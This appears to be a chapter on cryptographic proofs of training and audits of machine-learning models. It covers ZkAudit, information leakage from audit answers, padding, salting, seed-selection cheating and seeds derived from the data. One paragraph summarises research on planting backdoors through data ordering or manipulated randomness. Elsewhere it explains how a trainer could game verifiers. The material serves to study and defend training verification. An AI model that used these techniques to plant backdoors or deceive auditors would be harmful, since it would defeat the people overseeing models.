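Customers and regulators usually want to know more than whether the arithmetic was correct. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which is designed to answer further questions about the same hidden data and model. Allen and colleagues list it under provenance and audits, separately from Kaizen, although ZkAudit's first stage is also a proof of training.

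In that first stage, the trainer commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and posts the list. A source of verified randomness (covered in later sections) determines the order in which training uses the examples. Starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model, the trainer proves each batch update and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

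In the second stage, someone sends the trainer an audit function $F$. The trainer computes

$$a = F(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{weights})$$

and publishes $a$ with a proof that it applied $F$ to the committed values. Because the commitments are binding, both stages concern the same data and weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits:

| Audit | What the trainer computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
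| Censorship, within 5 percent | where an item ranks among 600 sampled items | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 percent | the same with 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a given work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | how recommendations change after retraining on altered inputs | $8,456 |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues claim that the verifier learns nothing about the data and weights except the output of $F$. In the simulation argument, the simulator therefore receives this output, $a$. If $F$ outputs the whole dataset, the simulator receives the whole dataset and the protocol is still zero-knowledge. They mention this case and reply that the trainer may decline to take part.

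The trainer therefore chooses to disclose each answer. How much an answer reveals depends on how $F$ is written. A copyright audit can output one "yes" or "no" for the whole collection, or a similarity score for each of the 1,020 images. The more precise censorship audit also reveals more, because a count out of 600 carries at most 9.2 bits of information and a count out of 14,979 carries at most 13.9.

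### Many small answers

An auditor can learn a secret by combining answers that each look harmless. Suppose the auditor may ask only whether the weight in the running example is at least some threshold. If the weight lies between 0.00 and 0.99 and has two decimals, there are 100 possibilities. Each well-chosen question roughly halves them, so seven answers are enough to find the weight, 0.52.

Averages have a similar weakness. If 1,000 borrowers earn 40,000 on average, and the average without one particular borrower is 39,990, that borrower earns

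$$1000 \cdot 40{,}000 - 999 \cdot 39{,}990 = 49{,}990.$$

A trainer who reviewed the two questions separately might have approved both.

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs that a bank's lending model meets supervisory limits, and gives a simple bound on what the results reveal. Each pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit, so $k$ answers in each of $T$ rounds reveal at most $T \times k$ bits, or 40 bits a year in the paper's example. The paper describes this bound as an upper limit, not a full analysis.

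Forty bits are far too few to describe a neural network, but they could single out one possibility among a trillion. The bound also limits only the amount of information, and one bit is enough to reveal that a particular patient's record was in the training data. The bound doesn't apply to numerical answers, such as the size of a lending gap.

Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If a lender usually answers fairness questions but declines the one about a certain neighbourhood, the auditor will infer that the answer is unfavourable. A trainer can avoid this by agreeing on a list of functions, and a limit on their number, before it knows the answers. It could also add random noise to each answer, but then it would have to prove that it drew the noise honestly.

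An auditor may misuse its choice of questions even if the underlying proof is secure. ZkAudit's proof system has honest-verifier zero knowledge, which is enough for its non-interactive proofs, but the auditor still selects $F$. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a 2026 study of cryptographic audits, analyses a protocol in which the auditor draws test examples at random after the trainer has committed to the model. The paper states that this protocol is zero-knowledge only against a semi-honest auditor, since a malicious one could replace the random examples with inputs chosen to probe the model. The result also requires that an honest trainer almost never fails the test, because a failure would reveal something about the model.

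### Facts that stay public

A claim that a proof "reveals nothing" needs a list of exceptions. *ReplayAudit* (2026) says a complete privacy argument should state which commitments, measurements, selections and outcomes remain public. Its own audit discloses the weights and batches needed to repeat selected steps. For a large language model, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists as public the architecture, the training objective, the evaluation text, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. Akgül and colleagues leave public the digests, the budgets and the fact that the run met its policy.

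The two systems described above expose much of their training configuration:

| Fact | zkDL | ZkAudit | A way to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | agreed beforehand | public | a larger proof that covers several architectures |
| Number of steps | agreed beforehand | visible if each batch has its own proof | dummy steps |
| Batch size | visible from tensor sizes | visible from the computation proved | dummy records in each batch |
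| Dataset size | at most steps × batch size, if batches supply all the data | one public commitment per example | one commitment to a padded dataset |
| Optimiser and learning rates | agreed beforehand | not specified | commitments with range checks |
| Which record each batch used | batch selection not specified | computable from public randomness | membership proofs with hidden positions |

An observer can also learn from timing. Someone who knows the trainer's hardware can estimate the length of a run from the dates of the data commitment and the final proof. Kaizen's proofs have a constant size, which hides the number of iterations, but a trainer who publishes a proof after each iteration reveals both the number and the pace. Publishing on a fixed schedule hides this but causes delay.

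### The cost of padding

*Padding* hides a size by rounding it up. The trainer conceals how many records it has by adding dummy records up to a public limit and committing to the enlarged dataset. Each record has a hidden bit that is 1 for real records and 0 for dummies, and the proof multiplies the record's gradient by this bit so dummies have no effect. The batch average must divide by the number of real records, not the padded batch size.

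The verifier then learns only the limit, but the trainer must include the dummies in the proof. One dataset in the ZkAudit experiments has 15,557 skin images, and rounding up to the next power of two, 16,384, adds about 5 percent. Another has 900,188 film ratings and would grow by 16 percent, to 1,048,576. A dataset just above a power of two would nearly double.

Padding can also weaken soundness. If the trainer can set the bits that mark padding after committing to the data, it can mark inconvenient records as dummies and leave them out of training. The data commitment must therefore include these bits, and anyone auditing the dataset's composition must count only the real records.

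Hiding the number of steps creates the same problem. The trainer can add dummy steps that leave the weights unchanged, so the verifier sees only the total of real and dummy steps. One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 takes 782 steps, so padding to 1,024 would add 31 percent to the proving work. But if the trainer decides which steps are dummies, it again decides when to stop, so the proof must enforce a stopping rule.

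Sun and colleagues also pad with zeros to fill incomplete blocks and bring tensors to convenient sizes. The padding is for efficiency and hides nothing, because both parties already know the real sizes.

### The cost of hiding batch positions

Public batch positions can expose the people who supplied the data. Suppose a clinic receives a proof that its image is at position 4,071 in the committed dataset. If the positions in each batch are public, the clinic can see which training steps used its image. If the trainer also publishes intermediate models, the clinic can study how the model changed at those steps.

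To hide the positions, the trainer must prove that each example belongs to the dataset without showing where. In a Merkle tree with 16,384 leaves, each example has a path of 14 hashes to the root, so a batch of 64 requires 896 hash calculations inside the proof at every step. If the positions are public, the verifier can check the paths itself, outside the proof. Akgül and colleagues offer both modes and report a total proving time of 17 to 31 seconds per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes).

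Sharma's hidden list of zeros and ones needs no tree, but it has one entry for every record in the dataset. With 15,557 records, selecting 64 examples takes 15,557 entries per step, or about 3.8 million in one pass. The permutations of Garg and colleagues are more efficient when training uses every record once per pass, because one permutation covers the whole pass. They do not suit a sampler that draws some records more often than others.

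### Commitments that reveal links or contents

A hiding commitment conceals its contents, but if the trainer reuses it, others can link the proofs that contain it. Two proofs with the same $c_D$ are for training on the same data, and two with the same $c_0$ are for training from the same initial weights. An auditor may want these links, but a competitor can use them to track a company's product line.

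ZkAudit's separate commitments reveal more detail. If a trainer reuses them for a new version of the model, anyone can count how many examples it added and removed. If one commitment disappears shortly after a customer asks the trainer to delete her record, an observer can guess which commitment was hers and look up the batches that used it. The trainer can prevent this by committing again with fresh random strings. If it later needs to show that two commitments contain the same data, it has to produce another proof.

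The random strings are also the only protection against guessing, which was already a threat to the records in Sharma's protocol. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume a hiding commitment scheme but say that, in practice, hashes of the data and weights can be published instead. In their security analysis, they add a random string, or salt, to the weights to prevent such guessing, known as a dictionary attack. They do not mention a salt for the training examples. They also describe the hash of the weights as the only public information from the first stage, although the protocol posts a commitment for each example as well.

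A rightsholder could search an unsalted list for a photograph's hash, but exact matching is as easy to evade here as in Sharma's protocol. The copyright audit compares image features instead. Without a salt, anyone could uncover personal records by hashing guesses and checking them against the list. A record consisting of a nine-digit customer number and a yes-or-no label has two billion possible values, and trying them all at a million hashes per second takes about 33 minutes.

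Every record needs its own salt. If all records shared one secret salt, outsiders could no longer test guesses, but two equal records would still have equal commitments.

### What the model gives away

Zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns from the proof, but the model's predictions can reveal much more. In the running example, a customer who submits $x = 1$ receives the prediction 0.52, which is the secret weight. A logistic regression model with 1,024 features has about 1,024 weights, and someone who receives exact probabilities can normally recover them with about that many queries. In both cases, the commitment to the model remains perfectly hiding.

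The weights can in turn reveal training data. Suppose an attacker knows the settings, the order, point A and the $x$ value of B, but not B's label $y$. After the step on A, the weight is 0.2, so

$$0.52 = 0.2 - 0.1\,(0.4 - y) \cdot 2,$$

which gives $y = 2$. In a loan model, this label could be whether a particular customer repaid. The proof of training makes the attack more reliable, because it assures the attacker that this exact calculation produced the published weight.

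Attackers rarely know so much about the training of a large model. Akgül and colleagues cite research finding that tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it was trained on a particular record. Someone who also has the seed and a short list of candidate datasets can do better by training on each candidate and comparing the results with the published weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe the open version of this test, in which the trainer releases the data, the seed and the weights so that a user can replay the run. The attacker replaces the released data with guesses. If the candidates in the running example are A with B and A with (2, 2.9), the results are 0.52 and 0.70, so the attacker can identify the right candidate from the published weight. With only one weight, an unrelated dataset can match by chance. For example, A followed by (4, 1.6) also gives 0.52. Such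 a match is very unlikely when a model has millions of weights.

Jia and colleagues showed that repeated runs of ordinary training diverge, which makes the comparison less reliable. A proof of training depends on exact integer arithmetic, which removes this noise and makes the test decisive. The attacker may not need the weights, because a few of the model's answers can be enough to tell two candidates apart. An unsalted commitment to the weights would let the attacker confirm an exact match.

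The attacker must run the training once per candidate. For the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, at about 12 seconds per run, a thousand candidates would take a little over three hours. But the number of candidates grows quickly if the attacker is unsure about several parts of the data. Twenty sources that the trainer may or may not have included make about a million combinations. The attacker also needs the order of the records. ZkAudit sorts them by their commitments, so individual salts would hide which record is in which position.

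A secret seed also blocks the test, because the attacker would have to try every possible seed for each candidate. But a verifier who cannot see the seed needs some other assurance that the trainer did not pick it to get a preferred model.

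## A trainer who tries many seeds: the optimum vicinity study, 2025

A trainer can meet every definition discussed so far and still pick the model it wants. It trains with one seed, looks at the result, tries other seeds, and proves only the run it likes best. This is seed selection, which Tan and colleagues call a rejection sampling attack. If half of all seeds put B first in the running example, a trainer that prefers 0.56 to 0.52 needs two attempts on average.

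None of the earlier guarantees fails. The initial weights and batches follow from the seed and every update is correct, so the statement is true and soundness doesn't rule out the proof. The extractor recovers the data, weights and seed of the proved run, but the proof contains nothing about the discarded runs. The relation specifies how the seed determines the batches, but not how the trainer chose the seed. The verifier can't detect the search by looking at the seed, because the three-hundredth seed tried looks as random as the first. A commitment to the seed before the official run doesn't prevent the search either if the trainer did its trial runs before committing.

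A trainer can choose among seeds only if the training algorithm makes random choices. Melissaris and colleagues define XGBoost training as a function of the dataset alone, $\mathcal{M} = \mathsf{TrainXGB}(\mathcal{D})$, so the trainer has no seed to choose.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose the outcome the trainer wants, such as the rejection of a particular loan applicant, has probability $p$ for each seed. If seeds behave like independent draws, $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the trainer succeeds with probability

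$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 300$, this is about 95 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes roughly $3/p$ attempts, so an outcome with $p = 0.1\%$ takes about 3,000. Two independent outcomes of 1 percent each occur together in about one seed in 10,000, so a trainer who wants both would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

The compute needed for training limits $k$, but the trainer doesn't have to prove trial runs. In Garg and colleagues' benchmark, plain training took about one second, so 300 trial runs would add five minutes to a proving job of more than an hour. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports 7 seconds for training and auditing on the same task, so 300 runs would take 35 minutes. A company that spends months training a large language model may be able to afford only one full run, but it could still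 try many seeds for a short fine-tuning stage.

Stopping unpromising runs early lets a trainer test more seeds with the same compute. If the trainer can tell after a tenth of a run whether a seed is promising, it can test 300 seeds and finish one of them with the compute of about 31 full runs. Some protocols reduce the compute per attempt further. Garg and colleagues' protocol uses a separate permutation for each pass, so the trainer can keep the earlier passes and retry only the last one. If a statement leaves the stopping time open, the model at each permitted stopping point is also a candidate. With ten such points, 300 seeds yield 3,000 models, but these count for fewer than 3,000 independent attempts because models from the same run resemble each other.

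The formula assumes that the trainer can only search over seeds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker who changes only the order of clean training data can stop a network from learning or give it a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs a backdoor for models built on randomly drawn features by manipulating only the draw. These attackers choose the order or the random numbers directly. A trainer who must expand a seed with a fixed generator can reach only outcomes that turn up in a feasible number of attempts, so a proof that ties all randomness to one seed excludes much of this manipulation.

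### The thousand-seed experiment

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five public datasets, using three quarters of each for training and the rest for testing. For each dataset, they trained a reference model with seed 0 and 1,000 more with seeds 1 to 1,000, keeping all other settings the same. They called a prediction confident if the reference model gave a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55. The last two columns show the share of test predictions that at least one of the 1,000 seeds reversed.

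| Dataset | Records | Features | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 30,162 | 44 | 3.67% | 43.48% |
| Bank (marketing) | 45,211 | 51 | 3.32% | 45.50% |
| Heart (health survey) | 246,013 | 121 | 1.50% | 48.90% |
| Chess1 (positions) | 524,287 | 19 | 13.54% | 44.60% |
| Chess2 (positions) | 1,048,575 | 19 | 13.40% | 44.63% |

The paper's introduction gives the maximum as 13.4 percent, slightly below the 13.54 percent in its results for Chess1.

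A trainer can't reverse all of these predictions, because different seeds reverse different ones and the trainer has to release a single model. The percentages are closer to the chance of success against one target. For a confidently classified chess position picked at random, there is about a one in seven chance that one of 1,000 seeds reverses the answer. For a record in the heart dataset, the chance is about one in 67. The threshold for confidence is also low, since a probability of 0.56 counts as confident.

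Another result in the same paper makes these figures hard to interpret. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best model, and training moves towards it from every seed. Tan and colleagues report that 1,000 models trained on Adult for 1,000 epochs all ended within $10^{-5}$ of that model, so any two are at most $2 \times 10^{-5}$ apart. By a formula given below, a record's feature vector would need a length of 10,000 for such a difference to move its prediction from 0.45 to 0.50. With 44 normalised features, the typical length is between 6 and 7.

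The reversals on Adult therefore can't come from models that had converged this well, even though the paper gives 1,000 epochs for both experiments. Perhaps the solver or the penalty differed, or the seed also changed which records went into the training set. The experiment is good evidence that seeds matter when models stop short of the optimum, but not that they matter for logistic regression trained to convergence, where the convergence result suggests that they hardly do.

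### Proving closeness to the best model

Later protocols try to control the seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe a way for the trainer to commit to it verifiably, and other designs take it from the verifier, a joint coin toss or a public beacon. Tan and colleagues instead remove the seed from the statement. In their protocol, the trainer proves that the committed model is close to the best possible model for the committed data, however the model was found.

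Let $L$ be the loss on the whole dataset and $w^*$ the weights that minimise it. A model $w$ is $\epsilon$-*vicinal* if

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \epsilon.$$

Nobody can compute $w^*$ exactly, but the gradient of the loss bounds the distance from $w$ to $w^*$. The gradient is zero at $w^*$. If $L$ is *strongly convex* with parameter $m$, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction, then the gradient at distance $d$ from $w^*$ has length at least $m \cdot d$. Therefore $d \le \|\nabla L(w)\| / m$.

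The value of $m$ is usually unknown, and for logistic regression it depends on $w^*$ itself. Many trainers add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss to prevent overfitting, a practice called L2 regularisation. The penalty makes any convex loss strongly convex with parameter at least $\lambda$, a public number, so

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}.$$

If the gradient has length 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the model is at most 0.004 from the optimum.

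The relation to be proved is much shorter than the training relation, with no initial weights, batches or steps. The statement contains the commitments, the loss function, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and the witness contains the data and the weights. The witness is valid if the commitments open correctly and $\|\nabla L(w)\| / \lambda \le \epsilon$. The security theorem assumes an ideal proof system that receives the committed data and weights from the trainer, so it also covers a trainer who prepares their own commitments.

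In the running example, take the average loss of A and B and add the penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$. The gradient is

$$(2.5w - 3) + 0.25w = 2.75w - 3,$$

and the best weight is 3/2.75, or about 1.09. The honest two-step result 0.52 has a gradient of −1.57, which gives a bound of 6.28, and 0.56 does little better. A verifier who asks for $\epsilon = 0.01$ rejects both. The trainer has to keep going until the weight is very close to 1.09, and by then it no longer matters which point came first.

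### What the distance says about predictions

A bound on the weights is useful only if it also limits what the model can say about a person. For logistic regression, Tan and colleagues show that the predicted probability for a record $x$ differs from the optimal model's by at most

$$0.25 \cdot \|x\| \cdot \epsilon,$$

because the function that turns scores into probabilities never rises faster than 0.25 per unit. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, most test records had a bound below 0.05, too little to carry a confident prediction across the 0.50 line. The guarantee has exceptions, since a record with $\|x\|$ above 20 has a larger bound.

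Tan and colleagues also drew 1,000 random models within distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum and counted reversals as before. The table gives the range across the five datasets.

| Source of the 1,000 models | Confident predictions reversed | Unconfident predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 1.50–13.54% | 43.48–48.90% |
| Within 0.1 of the optimum | 0.43–3.10% | 89.28–99.84% |
| Within 0.05 | 0.00–0.34% | 51.30–70.38% |
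| Within 0.01 | 0.00% | 10.14–15.87% |

At the loose limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the random models reversed about twice as many unconfident predictions as the seeds had. Even at 0.01, a trainer could choose the outcome for a sizeable share of the applicants with the closest cases.

Random models also understate what a cheating trainer could do. The trainer may present any model within the limit, so it can move the weights in the direction that most changes one applicant's score, whereas a random change mostly moves them in other directions. With 44 features, the deliberate change shifts the score about $\sqrt{44} \approx 6.6$ times as much as a typical random one. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, it could take an applicant whose feature vector has length 6.6 from 0.56 to 0.48, although none of the random models at that distance reversed a confident prediction on Adult. The formula covers deliberate changes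 as well as random ones, so a verifier should use it, not the sampled results, to set $\epsilon$.

### Three gaps between the true and the proved distance

The distance that the trainer proves is larger than the true one for three reasons.

The *strong convexity gap* arises because the bound uses the smallest possible curvature everywhere. The loss in the running example has the same curvature, 2.75, at every weight, so dividing the gradient by 2.75 gives the exact distance and the gap is zero. The curvature of the logistic loss varies, so the bound overestimates the distance wherever the curvature is above its minimum.

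The *regularisation gap* comes from using $\lambda$ in place of the unknown $m$. For a gradient of 0.001 in the running example, the true distance is 0.001/2.75, or about 0.00036, while dividing by $\lambda$ gives 0.004, eleven times as much. A larger $\lambda$ narrows the gap but pulls the weights towards zero and can make the model less accurate. On Adult, Tan and colleagues placed models within $10^{-4}$ of a reference model trained for many epochs. The two gaps together stayed below $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for every $\lambda$ they tried.

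The *numerical gap* comes from the proof system's whole-number arithmetic. An error in the wrong direction could make a distant model look close, so Tan and colleagues replace each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. For example, 0.13 times 2.50 is 0.325, which at two decimals becomes the interval from 0.32 to 0.33. They enclose the logistic function between two chains of line segments, one always below it and the other above. For positive scores the function bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and a chord (a line joining two of its points) lies below. For negative scores it is the other way round.

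The paper's instructions for the upper chain mistakenly repeat the choice of lines for the lower chain, and an implementation that followed them would be unsound. In the paper's plot, the upper chain never drops below the function, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

In 500 trained models, the numerical gap was between 0.0066 and 0.0082. This gap accounts for nearly all the distance in the final proofs, which ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0084 for logistic regression. Using more line segments would shrink it with modest overhead. All three gaps are safe for the verifier, because they can lead it to reject a good model but not accept a distant one.

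### Cost

The proof needs only one gradient over the full dataset, however long the training took. Tan and colleagues compared it with their own implementation of a conventional proof covering 1,000 epochs. When they wrote both computations as Boolean circuits, which work on single bits, the new circuit was up to 246 times smaller. They estimated that it was only 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller when both were written as arithmetic circuits, which work on field elements.

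These ratios depend on training for 1,000 epochs. Checking one gradient with intervals takes about as many Boolean gates as four ordinary epochs, so the check would save nothing for a model trained in three. In arithmetic circuits, the check breaks even at between about 220 and 270 epochs.

A proof took 13 minutes for the Adult dataset and almost five hours for the heart dataset. For Chess2, one party had to send 203 GB. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' protocol would need about 145 hours for 1,000 epochs on data similar to the heart dataset. They call their thirtyfold speed advantage rough because the two protocols use different proof systems.

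For these tests, the optimum vicinity study trained 1,000 models per dataset and generated a proof for the one with the smallest bound. This selection is harmless because it can only bring the model closer to the optimum.

### Choices that remain with the trainer

Optimum vicinity avoids two of the objections Garg and colleagues raised to proofs about the finished model, since it needs no formula for the best model and allows a small distance from it. But it doesn't show which algorithm the trainer ran. For example, a trainer who promised differential privacy must add random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. This noise moves the model away from the optimum, and a proof that the model is close to the optimum can't show that the trainer added it.

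The trainer may also be able to choose which optimum to approach. Tan and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one that gave the most accurate model. In the running example, these values give best weights of 1.20, 1.20, 1.15 and 0.86, and a trainer can prove closeness to any of them. The verifier therefore has to fix $\lambda$, or a rule for choosing it, before the trainer sees the results. The same applies to the features and the dataset, because changing them changes the optimum.

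Tan and colleagues extend the method to support vector machines, which classify records by the sign of $wx + b$ and penalise those on or near the wrong side of the boundary. The theorem assumes a loss without corners, but this penalty has one. The distance bound still holds if one replaces the gradient at a corner with the slope of any line that touches the loss there from below, but the bound may then stay large even for a nearly optimal model.

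The number $b$ is a more serious problem. The theorem's proof shows strong convexity only in $w$, yet training adjusts $b$ too. Suppose the record $x = 1$ has the label $+1$, the record $x = -1$ has the label $-1$, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. With $w = 2$ and $b = 10$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero, so checking only that gradient would certify the model as optimal. But $wx + b$ is 12 for the first record and 8 for the second, so the model labels both $+1$. Treating $b$ as another weight, with its own penalty and its own part of the gradient, would fix this.

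### Neural networks

Tan and colleagues say that standard L2 regularisation makes virtually all loss functions in machine learning strongly convex. This is true only if the loss is already convex, and a neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, generally isn't.

A network with two weights shows what goes wrong. Let it multiply its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and train it on point A alone, with input 1 and label 2. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.25$, the loss is

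$$\tfrac12 (uv - 2)^2 + 0.125\,(u^2 + v^2).$$

At $u = v = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the formula would certify a distance of zero from the optimum. The network predicts 0 there, but it predicts 1.75 at the actual optima, $u = v = 1.32$ and $u = v = -1.32$. A small gradient shows only that the loss is nearly flat at that point, and when there is more than one optimum, there is no single model from which to measure the distance.

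Tan and colleagues cite research that rewrites the training of some networks, including certain two-layer ones, as convex problems, which might allow their technique to apply to those networks. They concede that it can't apply to the networks whose training Kaizen proves. For these, a verifier who worries about seed selection has to control the seed.

Four of the same researchers have since proposed a different kind of certificate for neural networks. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) train a finished model for a few extra steps on small random batches and measure how much the steepness of its loss fluctuates. Across 1,152 image classifiers, a version using five steps, each on eight images, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the gap between test and training loss. Extrapolating from Kaizen's reported speed, they estimate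 that proving this score for a VGG-11 network would take 89 minutes, while proving the full training run would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years.

The certificate proves that the trainer calculated the score correctly. The evidence linking the score to model quality is experimental, and the trainer could still choose among all the seeds whose models score well enough. The score also has its own public seed, which determines the test batches. With five steps of eight images each, the score uses at most 40 of the 50,000 training images, so a trainer who knows that seed before committing to the model could tune it to do well on those images.

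## A seed computed from the training data: Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023

Computing the seed from the training data is one way to stop the trainer from choosing it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, two years before Tan and colleagues measured seed selection. They were worried about a different kind of cheating, in which a company trains on forbidden data $D^*$ but reports a harmless dataset $D$, with an invented training history that leads from $D$ to the same final weights $W^*$.

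### A history that fits only one dataset

In their setting, the trainer gives the verifier a transcript, which contains the ordered dataset, the hyperparameters $M$ and the saved checkpoints $J$. An honest transcript must pass with probability at least $1 - \delta_1$. For every feasible adversary that reports a false dataset $D \neq D^*$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{V}(D, M, J, W^*) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta_2,$$

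where $\mathcal{V}$ is the verifier's test and both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are far below one half. As in Garg and colleagues' definition, the forger may use more computation than honest training requires.

Choi and colleagues split this goal into two conditions. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier detects checkpoints that training on the reported data could not have produced. *Uniqueness* means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training also leads to $W^*$. A cryptographic proof of training ensures faithfulness by checking every update. It doesn't ensure uniqueness, because every update in an invented training history that uses the second dataset may also be correct.

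Suppose a company starts from 0 and secretly trains on A and the point (2, 4.7), which gives a weight of 1.06. It wants to report A and B instead. With the order A, B, a run that starts at $w_0$ ends at

$$0.6\,(0.9\,w_0 + 0.2) + 0.4 = 0.54\,w_0 + 0.52,$$

so the company claims that its random initial weight was 1 and gets 1.06. Choi and colleagues consider proof of learning's statistical test of the initial weights too loose to stop this, citing the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

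Fixing the initial weight at 0 isn't enough, because the trainer can also design the data. After the step on A the weight is 0.2, and a step on a point $(2, y)$ then gives $0.12 + 0.2y$, so the trainer can reach any result by choosing the label $y$. In a larger model, the trainer can add slight noise to real records until their gradients move the weights in the direction it wants, or look for an order of unaltered records that does the same. To do so, it must know what the weights will be when each record is used.

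### The seed formula

Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the initial weights and the order depend on every record. For records $d_1, \dots, d_a$ and a public hash function $H$, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\mathrm{rand}}\big),$$

where $\|$ joins strings end to end and $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Two public pseudorandom generators then give the initial weights $W_0 = G_r(s)$ and the order of the records $S = G_p(s)$. The order can also cover several passes through the data.

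A trainer who changes a label to steer one update now also changes the seed, and therefore the weights at which that update takes place. In the example, the company adjusted the label 4.7 for a run that starts at 0. If the new seed gives an initial weight of −0.5 and the same order of records, the run ends at 0.79 instead of 1.06. The defence would fail against records that push the weights in a chosen direction from almost any starting point, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make such records.

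The trainer holds out the last $n_v$ records in the order $S$ as the validation set. The seed therefore determines which records are in that set, which is useful for the early-stopping rules discussed earlier.

If the data arrive as a series of datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots$, the trainer computes a new seed from each one and continues training in the resulting order. Each dataset must be large enough that the trainer cannot try all its orders. Ten records have only 3.6 million orders, while twenty have more than $10^{18}$. In the printed formula, the seed for one dataset does not depend on the others, so a trainer could swap $D_2$ and $D_3$ without changing the initial weights or the order within either dataset. Including the previous seed in each hash would prevent this. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist until the model has acted.

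### Is a second dataset really out of reach?

A trainer can still keep the false dataset and try many seeds to find one that leads to $W^*$. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for a typical neural network. The $b$ units of a hidden layer can be renumbered in $b!$ ways without changing any prediction, which is 3.6 million ways for ten units and about $10^{158}$ for a hundred. Training from renumbered initial weights gives the same final weights, renumbered in the same way. Common initialisation methods make all these starting points equally likely, so the final weights are spread over at least $b!$ points. If those points lie far apart, very few seeds lead close to $W^*$.

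The argument fails when the renumbered results are the same or when all runs converge to the same model. Choi and colleagues give the example of linear models with a strongly convex loss, where a slightly altered dataset with a properly derived seed leads to almost the same weights. Tan and colleagues' distance bound relies on the same property, so their method works best where deriving the seed from the data gives the least assurance. Exact arithmetic helps somewhat, because a proof that the trainer computed the committed weights fails if the weights are only close.

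The argument also concerns only particular weights. A trainer who wants one loan applicant rejected would accept any of the many models that reject the applicant, however their units are numbered. Even if no feasible search finds a seed that leads to $W^*$, a short search may find one that leads to a rejection.

### When the verifier cannot see the data

The verifier in this protocol receives the data, code and checkpoints and promises to keep them secret. It recomputes the seed and rejects the transcript if $W_0$ does not match. It then checks the order of the training data, relying on the fact that a model does unusually well on records it has just seen. The verifier samples records that the transcript places just before a checkpoint and counts how many the model improved on by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the order is wrong, about half should pass this test, and the probability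 that 65 or more out of 100 do is only about 0.2 percent.

With a sample of 1 percent of the records, these tests add 1.3 percent to the computation for training. But they show only which stretch a record belongs to, so the verifier would have to re-run a stretch to detect a different order of records within it. In the main experiments, on the small language model GPT-2, a stretch had 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues also concede that a trainer can add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few stretches without being caught.

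A zero-knowledge proof of training replaces these tests with exact checks of every batch and update, but it must also prove that the seed is correct without showing the data to the verifier. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could disclose only hashes and supply the data on a secure computer cluster. The hashes in the seed formula have no salt, so publishing them would let anyone test guesses about the records, as in Sharma's protocol.

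An alternative is to hash the commitment, $s = H(c_D)$. The verifier can compute this without a proof because $c_D$ is public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues include a version of this in ZkAudit as a substitute for a public source of randomness. The trainer builds a Merkle tree over the commitments to the records and uses the root as random bits, hashing it repeatedly if it needs more. Akgül and colleagues publish the root of the dataset's tree and the seed for public sampling as separate items. Deriving the seed from the root would tie the batches to the data with almost no extra work.

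### Many datasets, many seeds

None of this prevents seed selection, because Choi and colleagues include $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ in the formula to let a trainer run several experiments on the same data with different seeds. Its 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion seeds, and the examples in the previous section needed only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

Removing $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ would not help much. The formula hashes the records in the dataset's original order, and even 13 records can be ordered in 6.2 billion ways. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues sort the commitments, so reordering the records has no effect in their version, but the trainer can still change the data. Leaving one record out of a dataset of 50,000 can produce 50,000 nearly identical datasets, each with its own seed. Changing an income by one cent also produces a new seed.

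If the commitments are salted, the trainer can change the seed without changing the data. A new salt for one record changes that record's commitment, and therefore the root of the tree and the seed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that the root can replace public randomness if the hash function behaves like a random function. Under that assumption, the trainer cannot predict a root without computing it, but it can compute as many roots as it likes and publish only the one it prefers.

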